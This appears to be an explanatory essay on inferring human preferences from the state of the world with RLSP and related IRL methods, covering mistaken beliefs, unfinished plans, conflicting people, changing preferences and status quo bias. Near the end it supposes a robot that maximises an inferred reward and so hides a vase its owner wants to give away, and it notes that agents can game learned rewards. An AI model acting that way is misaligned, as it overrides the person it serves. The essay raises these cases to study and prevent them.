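False beliefs can look like unusual preferences. If Alice thinks the vase is made of unbreakable plastic, she won't take care to avoid it, and a robot that assumes she knows it is glass will conclude that she doesn't mind breaking it.

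In an example from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), a person compares two short paths for a robot looking for treasure. One path goes to the left edge of a grid, and the other goes the opposite way. If she thinks that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, close to the treasure, she will prefer the first path. If the left edge is really a dead end and the learner assumes she knows this, the learner will infer that she values being at the left edge.

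Their solution scores a path by the rewards along it plus the value $V$ that she expects from its final state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T).$$

The learner estimates $r$ and $V$ together, so the high value the person gives the left edge goes into $V$, as a belief about what will happen next, and $r$ still rewards only the treasure. This method provably recovers the right goals if her beliefs about the future are consistent, even if they are wrong.

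The method depends on comparisons between paths that start in different states. If both paths in every comparison started in the same state, shaping would make goals and beliefs ambiguous again. Adding $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward and subtracting $\Phi$ from $V$ would change both scores by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and leave every choice unchanged.

A person may also simplify a situation without having any particular false belief about it. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she treats all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant. Standard IRL infers that she prefers fast food.

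Rane and colleagues infer the reward jointly with the simplified dynamics $\tilde{\mathcal T}$ that the person may have used for planning. In one test, a simulated person who ignored such shortcuts reached her favourite goal in only one of three mazes, because reaching it in the other two required a shortcut. Standard IRL confidently inferred the wrong favourite, while the joint method found the right one. In an experiment, the judgements of 100 participants were also much closer to the joint method's than to standard IRL's.

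The maze where the favourite could be reached without a shortcut was needed to identify the preference. A preference for the other goal would have explained the paths in the other two mazes just as well. The method also had to allow for the possibility that someone might overlook the shortcuts. It would not have helped with a misunderstanding that its designers hadn't thought of.

### When the ambiguity matters

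A robot doesn't need to know the exact reward if all the remaining candidates recommend the same action. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, most of the kinds of evidence they studied are enough to compute an optimal policy. One exception is error-free comparisons when outcomes are random. From these, the robot can learn that Alice prefers a good cake to an edible one and an edible one to a burnt one, but not whether she would take an even chance of a good or burnt cake over a certain edible one.

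An ambiguous reward can still be useful, as in route planning. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model that learned people's route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Shaped versions of the reward lead to the same recommendations as long as the roads and the way people travel stay much the same.

If someone adds a known reward without changing the dynamics or the discount factor, all shaped versions of Alice's reward still lead to the same behaviour as one another. In the two-room home, adding a reward of 2 for each step she begins in the hall would make her stay there under all three rewards in the table. But the robot may not be able to predict the effect of an added reward if it doesn't know the scale of Alice's own. If it knows only that she prefers the kitchen, being there might be worth 1 to her or 10, and adding 2 for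 the hall would draw her into the hall in the first case but not in the second. The robot faces this problem whenever it adds a specified reward to one inferred from a state.

Rawat and Rust show that rewards that were equivalent can stop being equivalent when the dynamics change. Suppose the robot has learned the version of Alice's reward with a kitchen potential of 10, stored as a reward for each action in each room. Someone then locks the kitchen door. The learned reward still gives 9 for trying to go from the hall to the kitchen, so the robot pushes against the locked door forever. If it had stored the same numbers as rewards for completed moves, a failed attempt would earn nothing. Potential shaping applied to completed moves preserves optimal behaviour under any dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same.

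Storing rewards for completed moves doesn't solve the problem with the oven. If a new oven burns every cake, baking is worth 0, 2 or −996 under the three rewards that fitted Alice's behaviour equally well. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a reward can depend on the outcome of an action, evidence from one environment places no limit on what that action is worth wherever its outcome probabilities have changed. The learner's assumptions then determine the value it gives the action. The proof does not carry over in this strong form to rewards that depend only on the present state or action.

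Combining kinds of evidence reduces the ambiguity only if they differ in which rewards they leave possible. Skalse and colleagues find that, within one environment, most of them leave similar sets of rewards possible. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later concludes that removing all ambiguity from IRL is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

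A robot can still check whether the ambiguity affects its next decision. Suppose one reward function gives a penalty of 4 for breaking the vase and 1 for the detour, and another gives penalties of 10 and 7. Both fit an intact vase equally well, and under both the robot should go round the vase in the original room. If someone moves the furniture and makes the detour twice as long, its penalty rises to 2 under the first function and 14 under the second. Going round is then still right under the first but wrong under the second, so the robot has a reason to ask Alice before it sets off.

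## Preferences that the state of the world does not show

A robot that knows the dynamics and uses sensible features can still infer the wrong preferences from the state of a room. RLSP also relies on assumptions that don't hold in everyday life: that one person with constant preferences produced the state, that she could have changed whatever bothered her, and that her plan ended when the robot arrived.

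### Things people never arranged

Rohin Shah gives the example of quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. Nobody can move or dim a quasar, so the sky would look the same whatever people thought of quasars, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The vase far from Alice's route was similar, except that she could have gone out of her way to break it.

One reply is that people have no strong preferences about quasars, though Shah isn't sure of that. A better reply is that a robot with an accurate model of the dynamics can infer what people couldn't affect and keep its prior about those things. But RLSP returns only one set of reward weights. If its prior is centred on zero, a weight of zero can mean either that Alice was indifferent or that the robot learned nothing. This ambiguity matters most for machines that can change things people can't. The full posterior would resolve it, because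 it would be narrow if Alice was indifferent and as wide as the prior if there was no evidence.

When the work on RLSP began, Daniel Filan raised a harder case, in which the world suits people but they didn't make it that way. People need oxygen because evolution adapted them to an atmosphere that already contained it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the atmosphere still suits people in spite of what they do to it, so RLSP would not infer that they want oxygen. It might even infer that they want more carbon dioxide, since they keep adding it.

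Physicists call a related problem the observation selection effect, meaning that observers can find themselves only in places where they can live. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) use this effect in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* to argue that observed human behaviour is a selected sample, and that collecting more of it does not remove the bias. In the oxygen case, a robot that finds living people will also find breathable air, whether or not those people have ever thought about the air.

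Rodemann and colleagues would rather give AI systems explicit principles, because people are better at stating sound rules than at following them. A rule about oxygen would be easy to write but also easy to forget, and state inference is supposed to supply the preferences that people forget to write down. Behaviour is a more promising source for this preference, because divers carry tanks and people open windows in stuffy rooms. An impact penalty could also protect the atmosphere without learning anything about people. Shah and colleagues consider preferences that the state does not show to be of limited relevance to household robots but possibly important for more capable systems, although even a household robot could make the air unsafe by running a gas heater in a closed room.

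### Plans that are still under way

The day before Alice moves house, her living room is full of boxes. She wants them only for moving her things to the new flat, but a robot using RLSP might conclude that she likes having them there, because the method treats that day as the end of her plan.

Shah says there was no good reason to give her a finite horizon. The researchers had followed maximum causal entropy IRL, where the assumption is more reasonable because the robot watches a whole demonstration. By the time they noticed the problem, the method was working well enough that they did not redo it.

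The repair is to model a person who will go on acting:

$$Q(s,a) = w \cdot f(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big], \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

These equations drop the time index from the earlier ones and add a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 to keep the totals finite. The robot still sums over the possible pasts that lead to the observed state, but Alice's past actions can now be worthwhile because of their effects after the robot arrives.

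Suppose packing gives Alice a reward of −2. Either she likes boxes and gets 3 from a room full of them, or she wants to move and gets 6 from being in the new flat. With $\beta = 1$, someone who likes boxes packs with probability 0.73. If the robot assumes her plan ends today, it expects someone who wants to move to pack with probability only 0.12, because she would gain nothing from it. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes 86% sure that Alice likes boxes. If it assumes she also plans for tomorrow, the probability that someone who wants to move will pack rises to 0.98, and the robot's belief that she likes boxes drops to 43%. A sensible prior about how many people like boxes would lower that further.

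The repair works only if the robot considers the possibility that Alice is moving house. Even then, a single state may not show whether she is moving out or has just moved in. The room could look much the same in both cases, but she wants the boxes carried to a van in the first and unpacked in the second.

### Wants that lost out to other demands

Lindner and Shah mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. They say it would be hard to infer from the room how clean he would ideally want it.

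The robot's model leaves out the uses Bob has for his time outside the room. Suppose a tidy room is worth either 4 or nothing to him. The robot subtracts 1 for the effort of tidying, but Bob has a deadline, so it should subtract 5 for the hour.

| Cost of tidying | Chance of a mess if he values tidiness | Chance of a mess if he does not | Odds that he does not care, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
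| 1, as the robot assumes | 0.05 | 0.73 | 15 to 1 |
| 5, because of the deadline | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.4 to 1 |

Once the robot accounts for how little time Bob had to clean, the mess is almost no evidence of his preferences. The robot could make this correction if it knew his calendar, or it could look at the room after he has had a free weekend, or ask him.

This limitation is a problem for household robots, which are most useful for chores that people do not find worth their time. Because Bob leaves those chores undone, state inference provides the least evidence about the work he would most like to hand over.

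### Several people with different wishes

Lindner and Shah point out that in any realistic setting many people act at once and constrain one another, and they expect this to require new algorithms.

People's unequal influence over a shared space is one source of error. Suppose Alice likes a room at 22°C, Bob likes it at 18°C, and the robot finds it at 19°C. If the temperature is an average of their preferences weighted by influence, Bob has three quarters of the influence. But the same reading also fits two people with equal influence who both like 19°C. The robot needs separate evidence about who controls the thermostat, or about the temperature each person chooses when alone.

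Unequal power also affects Shah and Krasheninnikov's proposal to identify background conditions by looking for what many people have in common. If every tenant keeps off a lawn because the landlord fines anyone who steps on it, the robot will find an intact lawn and a shared habit of avoiding it. The robot would be right to conclude that it should keep off the grass too, but not that the tenants like the lawn that way. It would serve them badly if it opposed a campaign by the tenants to turn the lawn into a playground.

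The state of the world can also be one that nobody wanted. Suppose 100 households live around a lake. Dumping waste in the lake raises a household's reward by 1 but lowers every household's reward, including its own, by 0.05. If they all dump, each gains 1 and loses 5. A robot that treats the dirty lake as one person's choice will conclude that the residents don't mind dirty water, since nobody who minded would give up 5 to gain 1. But each household controls only its own waste. Dumping raises its reward by 0.95 if it minds dirty water and by 1 if it doesn't, so with $\beta = 1$ it dumps with probability 0.72 or 0.73. One household's dumping is therefore almost no evidence about what it wants. A robot can avoid this mistake by modeling the households' choices separately, and ideally by finding out whether the residents would vote for a ban.

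Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, draw a more radical conclusion from outcomes like these. They argue that even coherent preferences often lead to failing societies, and that AI should not aim to satisfy aggregated preferences at all. For example, false stories spread faster online than true ones because people choose to share them, even though they say they want accuracy. Where bribery is routine, Kazeev and Phan expect an AI system that adapts to local preferences to help with the bribes. They want AI to aim for competence instead, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no local preference can override.

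These examples are good evidence that an outcome can differ from what people would endorse, but weaker evidence that their preferences are at fault. Someone who pays a bribe to get a permit may be in the same position as a household by the lake, and may prefer to live in a town where nobody pays bribes.

A robot that worked out everyone's wishes correctly would still have to decide how much weight to give each person. The state of the world can show how much influence people had, but not how much they should have had. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that the people affected negotiate the standards an AI system should follow. Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values could write those values into the agreement.

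### Preferences that change

The state of a home can reflect preferences from different times. The piano in Alice's hall may show only that she wanted to play ten years ago, since a piano is expensive to move and stays there if she does nothing. A recently tuned piano would be better evidence that she still wants to play, because pianos drift out of tune. Giving more weight to states that need upkeep therefore partly solves the problem.

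*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) studied how quickly preferences change, using judgements about kidney transplants. Participants completed up to five sessions over about two weeks. In each session they made 60 choices, each between two hypothetical patients who both needed the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and the time spent on the waiting list. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, in varying layouts so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions.

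On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated choices about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other.

A person's answers can change even when her preferences stay the same. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational person with fixed preferences gives her less usual answer 6% of the time if the options differ by 2.75, and 20% of the time if they differ by 1.4. The formula also predicts more changed answers for harder choices. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, and the longer the gap between two sessions, the less a participant's two models agreed. This is better evidence that preferences changed, because random errors alone would reduce agreement equally at every gap. But the trend was weak, with a correlation of only −0.12.

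Individual participants also differed widely from the average. The researchers split participants at the median on two measures, how consistent their answers were and how well the models trained on their separate sessions agreed. The more stable half on both measures included 147 people, and the less stable half on both included 153. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. When the researchers trained on one session and tested on later ones, that group's error rate rose significantly with time for three of the four training sessions.

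The more stable participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, so that their earlier answers better represent what they think, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers more representative. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and should also ask people for their reasons.

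The study used laypeople and hypothetical patients and covered only days. Alice's feelings about her vase are probably steadier than a stranger's view of a close medical dilemma. A home also results from thousands of decisions made over years, so the effects of passing moods should partly cancel out, but those of slow changes in preference do not. A robot that sees only the home's current state has even less chance than Keswani and colleagues of working out when or why those changes happened. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system that keeps to people's past preferences becomes steadily worse aligned as people change.

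### When the robot has shaped the state itself

The RLSP experiments avoid another problem because the robot observes the state only once, before it acts. A robot that lives with Alice would have reason to observe the state again, and by then it will have created some of the order it sees. The following analysis applies the RLSP model to that case and is not a published result.

Suppose the robot is 60% sure that Alice wants her books sorted by colour, so it sorts them. A month later it finds them sorted. Books end up sorted by colour with probability 0.5 if their owner wants that and 0.01 if she doesn't. If the robot forgets that it did the sorting, the likelihood ratio of 50 to 1 raises its belief to 99%, even though the books are sorted because it acted on its own guess.

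The repair is to put the robot's recorded actions $a^R$ into the past as known facts and add up only what Alice might have done:

$$p(s_0 \mid w, a^R) = \sum_{\text{Alice's pasts}} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, w)\; \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, a^R_t).$$

The robot then has to estimate how likely the books were to stay sorted. If the probability is 90% when she wants them sorted and 80% when she doesn't, the robot's belief that she wants them sorted rises only from 60% to 63%.

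Even with a complete record of the robot's actions, some difficulty remains because Alice adapts to the robot. She may stop tidying because the robot does it, or leave the vase on the floor because the robot always goes around it. Her policy $\pi$ then depends on what she expects the robot to do, so a model of how she behaved before the robot arrived will be wrong.

Alice's preferences may also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses the term "reward lock-in" for cases where interacting with an AI system unnaturally keeps a person's reward function from changing. A robot that puts everything back in its old place each night could cause this, because Alice would never live with a different arrangement long enough to find out that she preferred it.

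### The bias towards keeping things as they are

Since RLSP tends to rate the observed state highly, most of these errors make the robot more likely to preserve what it finds. Shah and Krasheninnikov regard some of this tendency as useful caution. If people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, most changes will make it worse, so doing nothing will often be one of a robot's better options.

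Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. In one of their examples, a survey asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable supplies and one with unreliable supplies, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the reliable group, 60.2% chose the service they already had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the unreliable group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the reliable group's. If people stick with whatever they have, the survival of an arrangement exaggerates how much they would want it if they were choosing afresh.

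Bostrom and Ord do not count every attachment as an error. In another experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% declined to swap their gift for the other. The students may have grown fond of their gifts. A robot should respect that kind of attachment, even if Alice's favourite mug is ugly and she got it by chance.

The reversal test for status quo bias applies well to inferred rewards. LessWrong's *Reversal Test* quotes the reasoning that if a quantity could take many values and few of them are even locally optimal, anyone who thinks the present value is one of those few should give a reason. Alice adjusts her thermostat every day, which is a reason to think its setting is one of them. There is no such reason for the mess on Bob's floor or the waste in the lake, since nobody has been free to adjust either.

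History provides the strongest case against preserving what exists. *ProgressGym* (2024) warns that AI systems could entrench the moral blind spots of their time, and cites the abolition of slavery as an example of the progress that has countered such entrenchment. The paper focuses on language models trained on human feedback, but a machine that inferred preferences from the state of a slave society would do at least as badly. It would find a social order that people had worked hard to maintain, and the people with the most reason to change that order would have had the least power to do so.

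So the value of this caution depends on what the machine can affect and for how long. A robot that leaves things as they are in one flat does little harm, because Alice can tell it to do otherwise. But machines that left a society's institutions as they are would favour the people who had arranged them.

### What an inferred reward is good for

Shah does not think a system should maximise the reward it infers from a state. Without a good model of people's mistakes, the system can't do better than they did, so maximising that reward will mostly mean leaving things alone. He thinks states are mainly useful for learning what not to do, which people find hard to put into words and seldom give feedback on. He would prefer to use them in systems that follow human norms while people keep control of the overall direction. He admits he can't explain how this would lead to a solution to AI safety.

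The experiments give his position some support. When RLSP overestimated how long Alice had been acting, it still learned what to avoid but inferred her preference for apples incorrectly. Lindner and Shah also caution that an agent can often game a learned reward, which is another reason not to maximise one. But the problems in this section affect prohibitions too, and RLSP would fail to learn "Don't use up the oxygen".

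It also matters how the robot uses what it has learned. Suppose it has inferred that intact vases are good and gets a reward for each one in the room. If Alice decides to give her vase away, the robot has a reason to hide it. A restraint on the robot's own actions avoids this. For example, it could pay a penalty for an action $a$ only when that action makes things worse, by the inferred reward, than doing nothing ($\varnothing$):

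$$\text{penalty}(a) = \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[w \cdot f \mid \varnothing] - \mathbb{E}[w \cdot f \mid a]\big).$$

If the vase will leave the room when the robot does nothing, the robot receives no penalty for letting it go and gains nothing by hiding it. The robot still receives a penalty for knocking the vase over. Under this rule, it would no longer pick apples without being asked, but Shah and colleagues themselves doubt that a robot should take on tasks nobody has set.

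A capable system might still find harmful actions that its inferred prohibitions don't cover. Shah thinks this is very likely if the norms never change, and less of a worry if they change as fast as the world does. Observing Alice's room once, on the day the robot arrives, would not keep the norms up to date. The robot would have to keep learning from her, including from her objections to actions it had treated as allowed.
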